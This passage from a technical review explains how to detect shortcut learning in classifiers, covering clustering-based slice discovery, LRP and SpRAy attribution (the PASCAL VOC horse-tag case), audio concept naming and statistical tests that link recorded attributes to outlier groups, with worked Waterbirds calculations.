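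The improvement was also uneven. Accuracy rose by 23.5 points for waterbirds on land, but only from 77.8% to 81.0% for landbirds on water. Using true group labels raised accuracy on landbirds on water to 89.7%. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that about two-thirds of the flagged landbirds were on land, so the retraining gave much of its extra weight to the wrong images.

All these results come from one dataset and one training run. Kumar did not try other amounts of blur, and the amount may matter a great deal. Water and forest remain recognisable by colour when blurred, so the shortcut still works and the memorised exceptions fail. Blurring would probably destroy a shortcut based on fine texture or a small mark, and the flagged images could then be the aligned ones.

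### Clustering the embeddings

Embeddings can show which of a network's misclassified examples belong together, which the errors alone do not. Most work that uses embeddings this way aims at slice discovery. A slice is a subset of the data whose members share an attribute and on which the model may do worse.

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, give a reason to expect such slices to show up. A network computes its scores from the last embedding alone, so it would be equally accurate on two groups within a class if their embeddings had the same distribution. A difference in accuracy therefore means that the distributions differ, and the larger the difference in accuracy, the more separable the groups' embeddings must be. Kumar's network was 36 points less accurate on waterbirds on land than on waterbirds on water, which implies only that the two distributions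 overlap by at most 64%. If the network is equally accurate on two groups, their embeddings may or may not differ.

GEORGE trains a standard network, reduces its final embeddings to a few dimensions and clusters them separately within each class. It then trains a new network to do well on the worst-performing cluster. Standard clustering algorithms often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and small clusters are the most likely to be rare groups with poor accuracy. Asking for more clusters finds them but also produces spurious ones. GEORGE therefore chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score, splits them further to look for small ones, and discards splits that appear spurious. Across four image datasets, it reduced the error rate on the worst group by 22% on average, while training with the true group labels reduced it by 51%.

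GEORGE divides up all the data, although only some of it is of interest. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, search directly for a region of the embedding space where losses are high. Each example gets a weight that falls with its distance from the centre of the region:

weight = max(1 − τ × (distance from centre)², 0)

Here τ controls how narrow the region is. The method adjusts the centre and τ to maximise the weighted average loss while keeping the total weight above a minimum. Without that minimum, the region would shrink to the single example with the highest loss. To find another region, the method lowers the losses of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

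The user chooses the size of the region. Regions holding 0.1% of the data were too small to show a common theme, and those holding 10% included too many low-loss examples, so d'Eon and colleagues settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. In a model that classified product reviews as positive or negative, they found a region of Spanish reviews. The model had been trained only on English and consistently classified these reviews as negative. The reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabelled, so someone reading only a list of the worst errors would have missed this problem.

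Spotlight ignores class boundaries. This helps when an error spans several classes, but d'Eon and colleagues warn that it can make Spotlight fail when the network has learned a shortcut. If the embeddings of a Waterbirds network mainly represented the background, the 56 waterbirds on land would lie among 3,498 landbirds on land. Even if the network misclassified all 56, the error rate in that region would be only 1.6%, too low for Spotlight to single it out. GEORGE avoids this problem by looking at one class at a time.

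### Describing and amplifying the slices

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaces the network's own embeddings with those of a separate model, such as CLIP, that represents inputs and text in the same space. It clusters the examples by their embeddings, true labels and predicted labels together, so that the members of a cluster tend to look alike and to be misclassified in the same way. Because the space also contains text, Domino can then describe each cluster with words that lie close to it.

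To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues generated 1,235 problems from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, a model did worse on a known slice because the slice was rare, its labels were noisy or a spurious correlation failed there. Domino found the slice in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%. d'Eon and colleagues dispute Spotlight's low scores in this comparison, which they think may have come from badly chosen settings.

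A large network can also memorise the conflicting examples so well that nothing distinguishes them from the aligned ones. In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues deliberately weaken the network by training it with a heavy penalty on large weights. Sagawa and colleagues had found on Waterbirds that such a penalty makes a network apply the shortcut to more of the conflicting examples. To choose the penalty without group labels, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues measure how much the probability given to the correct class varies among examples of that class, and pick the penalty that produces the most variation. A wide spread suggests that the network gives different probabilities to aligned and conflicting examples.

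FACTS tested the idea on photographs with six classes and six contexts, such as grass or water, in which each class appeared mostly in one context. At its best training accuracy, a standard network was only 0.1 percentage points less accurate on the conflicting training images than on the aligned ones. For the penalised network, the difference was 23 points. FACTS then clusters the images in each class using the penalised network's scores and CLIP embeddings, and lists the clusters from lowest to highest accuracy.

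FACTS's advantage over Domino depended on the number of groups. The two methods did equally well on Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, where each class has at most one conflicting group. In the six-class collection, each class had five conflicting groups. For each true group, Yenamandra and colleagues took the best-matching cluster and counted how many of its ten most typical members belonged to the group. When 95% of the images followed the correlation, the average was 62% for FACTS and 27% for Domino. Clustering by the penalised network's scores alone gave 58%, against 38% for CLIP embeddings alone, so the scores accounted for most of the difference.

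FACTS assumes that no example has more than one spurious feature. An image with two, such as a bird at sunset over water, could belong to either of two clusters.

### Slices made of concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these methods, tries to explain a model's errors using what the model itself computed. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts, such as a bird's size or wing colour, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. Anyone can overwrite a predicted concept and see how the class prediction changes.

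CB-SLICE starts from the validation examples that the model misclassified. For each class, it finds the concepts that would change the model's predictions most if altered, then clusters the errors by the model's scores for those concepts. The clustering favours slices whose members share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. To describe a slice, CB-SLICE alters each concept in turn and reports those that most affect whether an example belongs to the slice.

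Konforti and colleagues compared it with older methods on four datasets with known groups: Waterbirds, celebrity photographs, MetaShift and MNIST-Sum. In MetaShift, cats usually appear indoors and dogs outdoors. In MNIST-Sum, the task is to add two handwritten digits, and the pair 1 and 1 is usually red. The first number in each table cell is Precision@10, the score used for FACTS. The second is the share of the whole matching slice that belongs to the true group. HiBug2 checks the model's accuracy on combinations of automatically generated concepts, and K-means is a standard clustering algorithm.

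| Method | Waterbirds | Celebrity photographs | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| Domino | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
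| K-means | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.08 |

These scores are averages over five runs, using one method of training the concept model. CB-SLICE did best in every column except the first MetaShift score, where it tied with GEORGE. Spotlight failed on Waterbirds, as d'Eon and colleagues had predicted it would for a model with a shortcut.

The comparison favours CB-SLICE partly because it clusters only errors, whereas GEORGE and Domino cluster everything. With error rates like those of Kumar's network, conflicting images would make up 5% of data drawn in the training proportions but 45% of the errors, so a random slice of errors would beat most of the second scores in the Waterbirds column. Konforti and colleagues agree that this probably explains much of the advantage. A developer could also keep only the errors before using any of the other methods.

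The more serious objection is that all four concept lists already included the spurious feature. The Waterbirds list, for example, contained the background along with 112 annotated properties of the birds. CB-SLICE can identify the responsible concept in a long list, but it cannot identify one that is missing from the list. It also diagnoses the concept model, which may not have the same shortcuts as the network a developer intends to use.

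Scores for a single method also vary widely between studies. Yenamandra and colleagues measured a Precision@10 of 1.0 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues measured between 0.53 and 0.72. Yenamandra and colleagues used the standard test set, where half of the images in each class conflict with the shortcut. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where conflicting images are rare. This is closer to what a developer would face with an unknown shortcut.

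Within these limits, the concepts can correct a hasty diagnosis. In one slice, the model mistook landbirds on water for waterbirds because of the background combined with a wrong prediction that the birds were medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. The background alone doesn't explain the errors, since the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly.

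### Whether people can interpret the slices

A slice is useful only if someone can recognise what its members share. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that when people inspected the examples in earlier evaluations, the slices often matched no concept a specialist would understand. They add that even when the examples do share an attribute, it can be hard to spot.

The inspections by d'Eon and colleagues gave mixed results. In a model that predicted gender from photographs of faces, Spotlight's regions were easy to name: faces in profile, children, and faces in shadow or partly covered. GEORGE's clusters from the same model had little in common beyond their label. The researchers could not find a pattern just by reading the product reviews in a region, so they compared word frequencies. For a model that answers questions about a text, they found little beyond broad topics, and they could not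 judge some chest X-ray clusters because they were not radiologists. They were also judging their own method, so their findings are weaker evidence than a test with independent readers would be.

Benchmark scores measure overlap with a group that somebody has already named, so they are not conclusive when the shortcut is unknown. Automatic descriptions make a slice easier to understand but may be wrong. For one slice of misclassified women in the celebrity photographs, Konforti and colleagues report that Domino's description included the word "man". The descriptions come from a separate model of images and text, so they reflect how that model represents the pictures, which may be unrelated to why the classifier failed.

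### Attribution by layer-wise relevance propagation

Attribution maps bear more directly on why a network made a decision. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces such a map by dividing the score for a class among the pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards, passing each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, to the units that fed it:

relevance of unit *i* = sum over units *j* in the next layer of (contribution of *i* to *j* / all contributions to *j*) × relevance of *j*

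Suppose the score for "horse" is 4, with 3 coming from unit A and 1 from unit B. These numbers are the units' relevances. If one pixel supplied two-thirds of A's input and a second pixel supplied the rest, the first receives a relevance of 2 and the second receives 1. If a third pixel supplied all of B's input, it receives 1. The pixels' relevances add up to 4, the original score. LRP thus divides the score among the pixels, whereas gradient-based methods measure how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel.

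An LRP map explains only one decision, so a person looking for an unknown shortcut might have to inspect thousands of maps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) therefore introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. SpRAy computes an LRP map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups them using spectral clustering.

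Spectral clustering treats the maps as points in a network of links, where each link has a weight that expresses how similar two maps are. From these weights it forms a matrix called the Laplacian:

Laplacian = *D* − *W*

*W* contains the similarities between maps, and *D* has each map's total similarity to the others on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, which is built from *W* and *D*, indicate how many clusters there are. Each cluster with no links to the rest contributes an eigenvalue of exactly zero, and each cluster with only weak links contributes one close to zero. When the eigenvalues are sorted from smallest to largest, the number of clusters is the number of eigenvalues before the first large jump, called the eigengap.

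Suppose two maps highlight a horse and two highlight a tag, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2, so the largest jump comes after the second, which indicates two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.4 has positive entries for one pair and negative entries for the other, so the signs show which cluster each map belongs to.

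### The horse tag and the aeroplane border

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers of photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both were highly accurate on test images of horses.

The LRP maps showed that the two classifiers reached their decisions differently. For some horse pictures, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a line of text giving the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag, which was distinctive of that class, and nobody had noticed this in the years the collection had been in use.

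SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horses into four clusters. In one, the classifier detected a horse and rider, and in another, it detected wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two, one for portrait pictures and one for landscape pictures, it detected the source tag. The tag probably produced two clusters because SpRAy compares maps position by position, and the tag sits in a different place in each format. A cue whose position varied from picture to picture might not form a cluster at all.

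The researchers then cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari was enough to change the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The neural network also used a shortcut, but for a different class. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the borders. The borders of aeroplane pictures are mostly plain blue sky, so the padding looked uniform, and the network had learned to use this as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye. They noticed it after SpRAy showed large eigengaps for the aeroplane class, and changing the padding method then strongly affected the network's output.

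SpRAy produces clusters of maps, and a person still has to look at each one and decide whether the highlighted feature is legitimate. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out that this becomes a considerable burden with hundreds of classes, and they extend SpRAy to automate more of the search in ImageNet. They also expect natural cues to be harder to find than an attacker's trigger, because these cues nearly always appear together with valid evidence for the class and so influence the decision less. The maps are also not completely reliable, since a network can be manipulated to produce arbitrary maps while its predictions stay the same.

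Attribution maps also cannot distinguish a cue from the object when both occupy the same place. For example, a map that highlights a bird does not show whether the network used the bird's shape or its colour.

### Naming the cues in sound recordings

SpRAy leaves people to name what the explanations have in common. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) automates that step. The method needs only the classifier's outputs. It divides a recording into 0.1-second segments, silences different combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from which segments were silenced. It uses this model to find the segments that matter most, then silences all but the top 10% of segments.

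Six audio models then describe what remains. A language model extracts five recurring concepts from the descriptions of 30 recordings in a class, choosing concepts that are distinctive of that class. A concept counts only if at least three of the six audio models produced it.

Bolaños and colleagues tested the method on five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings: applause with laughter, dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with male speech, and liquids with female speech. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings where the second sound always accompanied the first, and another on recordings without the second sound. They counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier trained on the paired sounds did significantly worse when the second sound was missing. This happened with every pair except dogs and clocks. The drop was largest for liquids, where the classifier's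 average accuracy on liquids and other sounds fell from 85% to 58%.

The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts: "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". None of these appeared for the classifiers trained without the second sound, and its output for dogs didn't mention clocks. For wind, it produced only "continuous sound", so a listener would have to go back to the recordings. One of the six describing models had identified wind, but the agreement requirement, which was meant to filter out errors, also removed this correct answer.

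It missed some errors. The concepts for applause without laughter included "explosion", apparently a misreading of dense clapping. A small dog's high-pitched bark was labeled "sneezing". The applause concepts also included "crowd noise", which was present in most of the recordings and may be a cue the researchers had not planned. A person still has to listen to the recordings before accepting any of these names.

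### Correct decisions made for the wrong reason

The tagged horses are a useful test for all these methods because the Fisher vector classifier usually got them right. Just Train Twice cannot find such a group, because its error set leaves out every correctly classified example. Kumar's blur test does not depend on errors, and many of the images it flags are correctly classified exceptions that the network has memorised. But it misses the thousands of aligned Waterbirds images that the network classifies by their background, because the background is still recognisable after blurring. Nobody has tested whether it would flag the tagged horses, but it might if blurring made the tag unreadable and the classifier had no other evidence.

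Clustering embeddings can separate out a group that the model classifies correctly. In a model that distinguished benign from malignant skin lesions, Sohoni and colleagues found that benign lesions photographed with a brightly coloured patch were separable from the rest, even though the data had no labels for the patches. Deciding which clusters to examine is harder, because methods that look for errors can miss such a group. Spotlight looks for high losses, Eyuboglu and colleagues define a slice as a group on which the model does worse, and CB-SLICE removes all correct decisions before it starts.

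FACTS gives the clearest example of how a search for low-accuracy groups can discard evidence of the shortcut. Among photographs of birds, it found a cluster of birds on water with 21% accuracy, one of birds at sunset with 22%, and one of birds on grass with 100%. Yenamandra and colleagues note that the last cluster is easy to discard because its accuracy is high. But grass was the spurious feature, which this cluster shows directly, while the other two only show what happens without it.

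Errors can also help to identify the cue behind correct decisions. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) compares examples that a network correctly assigned to a class with examples that it wrongly assigned to the same class. It searches for components of the embedding that both sets share and that are enough on their own to produce that prediction. For example, a waterbird on a lake and a landbird mistaken for a waterbird might share a component that represents water. The method requires some errors, and Zheng and colleagues use held-out data to make sure they find them. A shared component may also represent a legitimate resemblance between the classes, and someone has to work out what each component represents.

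Of the three sources of evidence, only explanations can reveal a shortcut that never fails. SpRAy separated the tagged horse images from the others even though the classifier assigned both groups the same label. In the audio experiments, explanations pointed to the laughter even though an error-based search would have found no outlier group. The second sound accompanied every training example of its class and no example of any other, so there were no exceptions for the classifier to get wrong.

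## Measuring which recorded attributes go with the outliers

Many datasets record attributes of each example, such as the camera, the hospital, the date or the patient's age. If a shortcut produced an outlier group, some attribute connected with the shortcut should be more common inside the group than outside it. Comparing these frequencies can therefore suggest a cause that nobody has noticed in the images, even when many of the flagged examples are false alarms.

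### The procedure

The analyst starts with examples that a detection method has flagged as outliers, or with a continuous score for every example, such as its margin or loss. The steps are:

1. Make a table with one row per example, giving its class, its outlier mark or score, and all its recorded attributes.
2. Separate the classes.
3. Within each class, measure how strongly each attribute is associated with the outlier mark or score.
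4. Estimate how often chance alone would produce an association that strong.
5. Raise the standard of evidence to allow for the number of attributes tested.
6. Rank the attributes that remain by the strength of their association.

A missing entry should count as a separate value, because entries are seldom missing at random. For example, a hospital may skip a test for patients who seem well, so a missing result can indicate that a patient seemed well.

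### Measures of association

For a yes/no attribute, each example in a class falls into one of four cells:

| | Outlier | Not an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | *a* | *b* |
| Lacks the attribute | *c* | *d* |

The risk ratio compares the outlier rates in the two rows:

risk ratio = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

A risk ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio of 3 means that examples with the attribute are three times as likely to be outliers. The ratio is easy to interpret but ignores how many examples have the attribute. The phi coefficient takes that into account:

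phi = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes/no variables. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the outliers are exactly the examples with the attribute. It cannot reach 1 if the attribute is much rarer or much more common than the outliers, so a moderate phi may be close to its maximum.

Rank correlation suits a continuous outlier score and an attribute with a natural order, such as age or text length. Spearman's version replaces each value by its rank and correlates the ranks. With *n* examples and no ties, it is:

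rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

If five images with brightness ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have loss ranks 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, the squared differences between ranks add up to 4, and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Rank correlation uses only the ranks, so one image with an enormous loss cannot dominate it. But it can miss a relationship that changes direction, such as when both very short and very long texts are outliers.

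Mutual information handles attributes with several unordered values, such as hospital or camera model:

mutual information = uncertainty about the outlier mark − uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known

Uncertainty here is entropy, the sum of −*p* × log₂ *p* over the possible values, in bits. Mutual information captures relationships of any shape but doesn't indicate their direction. In a finite sample, it also tends to be higher for attributes with many values. An irrelevant attribute with 50 values, recorded for 500 examples, would score roughly 0.07 bits by chance. The analyst should subtract the amount expected by chance before comparing such an attribute with a yes/no attribute.

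### The background in Waterbirds

Kumar's blur test flags training images when blurring them changes the network's decision. The worked example below uses counts calculated from the percentages Kumar reports for each group.

| Images | Background | Flagged | Not flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | water | 130 | 54 | 70.7% |
| Landbirds | land | 256 | 3,242 | 7.3% |
| Waterbirds | land | 39 | 17 | 69.6% |
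| Waterbirds | water | 37 | 1,020 | 3.5% |
| Both classes | water | 167 | 1,074 | 13.5% |
| Both classes | land | 295 | 3,259 | 8.3% |

Applying the formulas to these counts gives:

| Attribute and class | Risk ratio | Phi | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, among landbirds | 9.7 | 0.45 | 0.082 bits |
| Land, among waterbirds | 19.9 | 0.57 | 0.107 bits |
| Water, both classes pooled | 1.6 | 0.08 | 0.004 bits |

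The association is strong within each class. Most flagged images still have the usual background for their class, so the pattern appears only in comparison with the unflagged images. Among landbirds, phi could not have exceeded 0.67, because the test flagged about twice as many landbirds as there are landbirds on water.

The risk ratio for waterbirds is about twice that for landbirds, although the test flagged about 70% of each conflicting group. The ratios differ because the test flagged aligned waterbird images half as often as aligned landbird images. A larger risk ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean more of the conflicting examples are outliers.

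Pooling the classes hides the pattern because water goes with the outliers among landbirds and with the ordinary images among waterbirds, so the two associations largely cancel. Even the direction of the pooled result depends on the mix of classes. If the classes were the same size and 95% of each were aligned, with flag rates unchanged, the test would flag 6.9% of images on water and 10.4% of those on land. The pooled risk ratio for water would be 0.66, so water would appear to make an image less likely to be an outlier.

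The measures can also disagree about rare attributes. Suppose four landbird photographs were taken through a scratched lens and the test flagged three of them. The risk ratio would be 7.2, not far below the ratio for water, but phi would be only 0.07, because the scratch could account for only three of the 386 flagged landbirds. Ranking by phi favours attributes that explain much of the outlier group, while ranking by risk ratio can bring up rare attributes with strong effects, so an analyst looking for an unknown shortcut should examine both.

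### Separating associations from chance

A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce an association as strong as the observed one. The analyst shuffles the outlier marks among the examples of a class, recalculates the association and repeats this many times. The p-value is then:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with an association at least as strong) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Among the landbirds, shuffling would put about 19 of the 386 flags on images with water, with a standard deviation of about 4. The actual number is 130, so essentially no shuffle would match it. With 9,999 shuffles, the p-value would be 0.0001, the smallest possible with that many shuffles.

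With thousands of examples, even a weak association can have a small p-value. In the pooled Waterbirds data, about 120 flags would be expected on water by chance, but 167 occurred there, more than five standard deviations higher. The association passes any usual significance test, even though phi is only 0.08. A significance test can rule out chance, but the ranking of attributes should depend on the size of the association.

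The shuffling must also keep related examples together, such as X-rays from the same patient. Ten X-rays from one patient probably share a scanner and a level of difficulty, so shuffling them separately would treat one coincidence as ten pieces of evidence.

Testing many attributes creates false alarms. If an analyst tests 40 irrelevant attributes at the 5% level, about two will appear significant. The chance of at least one false alarm is 87% if the tests are independent. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) notes that even eight tests have a 34% chance of producing one.

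The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 attributes, a p-value must be at most 0.05/40 = 0.00125 to count as significant, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. A permutation test then needs at least 799 shuffles, since fewer could not produce a p-value that small.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the attributes that the analyst reports. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its position:

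limit for the *i*-th smallest p-value = (*i* / number of tests) × chosen rate

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, which is its rank times the chosen false discovery rate, divided by the number of tests. It accepts every attribute up to the last one that meets its limit. Suppose the five smallest of 40 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0012, 0.003, 0.02 and 0.04, and the others are above 0.05. At a false discovery rate of 5%, the first five limits are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375, 0.005 and 0.00625, so the procedure accepts three attributes. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would accept two, and no correction would accept five. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg standard usually suits this search, because the attributes are only candidates for further testing and missing the responsible one may be worse than checking an irrelevant one.

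Shuffling can also correct for the number of tests. After each shuffle, the analyst records the strongest association among all the attributes, then checks how often it exceeds the association in the unshuffled data. This accounts for correlated attributes, such as hospital and scanner model, which the Bonferroni correction treats as separate chances of a false alarm.

No correction helps if the analyst chose the outlier threshold or the clusters because they made some attribute stand out. The safest remedy is to choose candidate attributes using one part of the data and test only those on another part.

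### Searching combinations of attributes

A shortcut may depend on a combination of attributes, such as portable X-rays from one hospital. Data management researchers have developed several ways to search such combinations.

One line of work began with unusual results in databases. *Scorpion* (Wu and Madden, 2013) starts from an outlying total or average, such as one hour's mean temperature, and looks for conditions that describe the rows responsible for it. Wu and Madden tested the system on sensor-network data and campaign-finance records, and it ran orders of magnitude faster than a naive search.

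A later system, MacroBase, explains outliers in a continuous stream of data. It uses the risk ratio to measure how strongly an attribute or combination of attributes indicates that a data point is an outlier, according to *Sketching Linear Classifiers over Data Streams* (2017). The paper proposes fitting a classifier that predicts the outlier mark from all the attributes at once, and reports that the classifier's weights correlate strongly with the risk ratios. In logistic regression, the weights are logarithms of odds ratios, which can be much larger than risk ratios when outliers are common. For landbirds on water, the odds ratio is 30 and the risk ratio is 9.7. Fitting the attributes together can help separate overlapping attributes, though no method can separate two that always occur together.

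*Effective Discovery of Meaningful Outlier Relationships* (2019) groups MacroBase with Data X-Ray, which traces data errors to the process that generated them. Once someone has marked the outliers, tracing them to a shortcut is the same statistical problem, although neither system was designed for that purpose.

Slice Finder, which Chung and colleagues built for checking trained models, defines a slice as all examples that meet one or more conditions, such as "country is Germany and gender is male". It compares the model's average loss in the slice with its average loss on all other examples. A slice must pass two tests. The first is Welch's t-test, which checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain without assuming that losses vary equally in both sets. The second is a minimum effect size:

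effect size = √2 × (mean loss in slice − mean loss elsewhere) / √(variance in slice + variance elsewhere)

A common rule of thumb calls an effect small at about 0.2, medium at 0.5, large at 0.8 and very large at 1.3. In a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, the loss was 0.35 overall, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for people with doctorates. The effect size was 0.28 for men and 0.33 for people with doctorates.

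The search starts with single conditions and adds one at a time. It extends only slices that have not already passed both tests, and it gives priority to slices with few conditions and many examples. In Waterbirds, with the blur test's outlier marks in place of the loss, the background alone would not qualify, since the effect size for water is 0.17. Adding the bird's class produces "landbird on water", with an effect size of 1.7, and "waterbird on land", with 1.6. If the class is one of the attributes, a search over combinations can therefore find an association that is too weak to qualify when the classes are pooled.

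The number of combinations grows quickly as conditions are added. With 40 yes/no attributes, there are 80 single conditions, 3,120 combinations of two and 79,040 combinations of three. If none of them were associated with the outliers, testing them all at the 5% level would produce about 4,100 false alarms. A Bonferroni correction would require p-values below about 0.0000006, and a permutation test would need more than 1.6 million shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

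Chung and colleagues argue that the standard corrections for multiple testing are poorly suited to this search, because they require the number of tests in advance or become too strict as it grows. Slice Finder instead uses alpha-investing, which treats the tolerated error rate as a budget. Each test uses some of the budget and each discovery adds to it, so the number of tests need not be fixed in advance. The method limits the ratio of expected false discoveries to expected total discoveries. Slice Finder uses the whole budget on each test, on the assumption that most true discoveries are among the large slices it tests first. That assumption is doubtful for shortcuts, because conflicting groups are often small.

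Small groups are also hard to confirm. Suppose that 10% of a class are outliers, and that a combination of attributes picks out five examples, three of them outliers. A group of five would contain at least three outliers by chance about 0.9% of the time, so about nine of every 1,000 irrelevant groups of this size would do so. For a group of 20 with the same 60% outlier rate, the probability of at least 12 outliers is about 0.00000006. Only the larger group would remain significant after correcting for 1,000 tests, although the attributes may have the same effect in both.

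Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object to Slice Finder's rule against extending a slice that has already qualified, because this can hide the slices with the largest errors. If all X-rays from one hospital qualified, for example, the search would not discover that the problem was confined to its portable scanner. They replace the tests with a single score:

score = α × (mean error in slice / overall mean error − 1) − (1 − α) × (number of examples / slice size − 1)

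The first part raises the score of slices with a high error rate, the second lowers the score of small slices, and α sets the balance. SliceLine finds the highest-scoring slices exactly, without checking every combination. Adding a condition can never increase a slice's size or its total error, so the algorithm can calculate an upper limit on the scores of all more specific versions of a slice and skip them if the limit is too low. On an advertising dataset with 192 million rows, only 209 of about 76 million attribute values were common enough to consider, and searching combinations of up to six took under 45 minutes.

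The balance set by α strongly affects which shortcut groups SliceLine reports. If the blur test's marks are used as errors and α is 0.95, the value in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments, landbirds on water would score 4.8, waterbirds on land 1.7, and water alone 0.2. With α = 0.5, all three scores would be negative and SliceLine would report none of these groups. Waterbirds on land score above zero only if α exceeds 0.93.

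SliceLine also ignores slices with fewer than 32 examples or less than 1% of the data, whichever limit is higher. The limit for Waterbirds is 48 images, so the 56 waterbirds on land barely qualify. For the celebrity photographs, the limit would be 1,628 images, which would exclude the 1,387 blond men on whom Sagawa and colleagues' network did worst. Searching only within the blond class would lower the limit enough to include them.

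Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely because slices are typically large and people inspect the results. Their argument is less convincing for slices near the minimum size of 32 examples. If 10% of all examples were outliers, about 33 of every 10,000 irrelevant slices of that size would have an outlier rate of at least 28% by chance.

*AutoSlicer* (2022) keeps the statistical tests but uses them to guide the search. It keeps candidate slices in a queue sorted by p-value, adds conditions to them one at a time and discards slices below a minimum size. In the pooled Waterbirds data, water has a tiny p-value despite its weak association, so the search would probably reach the conflicting groups early.

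### Attributes that nobody recorded

Photographs rarely come with a record of what they show. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) generate one automatically in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. Specialists first list the attributes that matter for an application, such as a pedestrian's clothing colour or how much of the body is hidden. CLIP then labels every image with these attributes, and SliceLine searches the labels for combinations, called slices, with high error rates. Nine yes/no attributes give 162 slices with one or two conditions.

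Wrong labels weaken the measured association between an attribute and the outliers. Suppose that 70% of images with hats are outliers, compared with 10% of the others. If only half of the images labelled "hat" really show one, the outlier rate among them will be 40%. If 2% of the images labelled "no hat" do show one, the outlier rate in that group will be 11.2%. The risk ratio then falls from 7 to 3.6.

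Gannamaneni and colleagues reverse this calculation. The precision of a label is the share of images carrying it that deserve it, which they estimate by having people check 60 images per attribute. The corrected rate is:

true rate = [rate with "yes" label × precision of "no" − rate with "no" label × (1 − precision of "yes")] / (precision of "yes" + precision of "no" − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.4 × 0.98 − 0.112 × 0.5) / 0.48 = 0.7, the original rate. If the denominator is close to zero, the labels carry almost no information about the attribute, and the method discards the slice.

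A test of the correction used the celebrity photographs, whose true attributes are known. The network had to recognise that each picture showed a person, and did so for 94.4% of them. Most of the weak slices involved hats, probably because the network classified the hat instead of its wearer. For women in hats, the estimated error rate was 38% with CLIP's labels and 61% after correction, compared with 69% with the true labels.

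The correction improved the estimates on average but often overcorrected. In the seven slices the method ranked highest, the uncorrected rates were all too low, by an average of 16 percentage points. After correction, six of the seven rates were too high, and the average error fell to 10 points. For people in hats without beards, the corrected rate was 69% and the true rate was 51%. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that, for safety, overestimating a weakness is better than underestimating it. The correction also removed a misleading slice from the top of the ranking, people with hats and pale skin. CLIP labels pale skin poorly.

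The simple correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the network's, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. Shortcuts could violate this assumption badly, because a labelling model may have learned the same association as the classifier. If CLIP tended to infer water from the presence of a duck, it would mislabel ducks on land as ducks on water, moving the examples that expose the shortcut into the aligned group. People who check the labels should therefore include many of the outliers in their sample.

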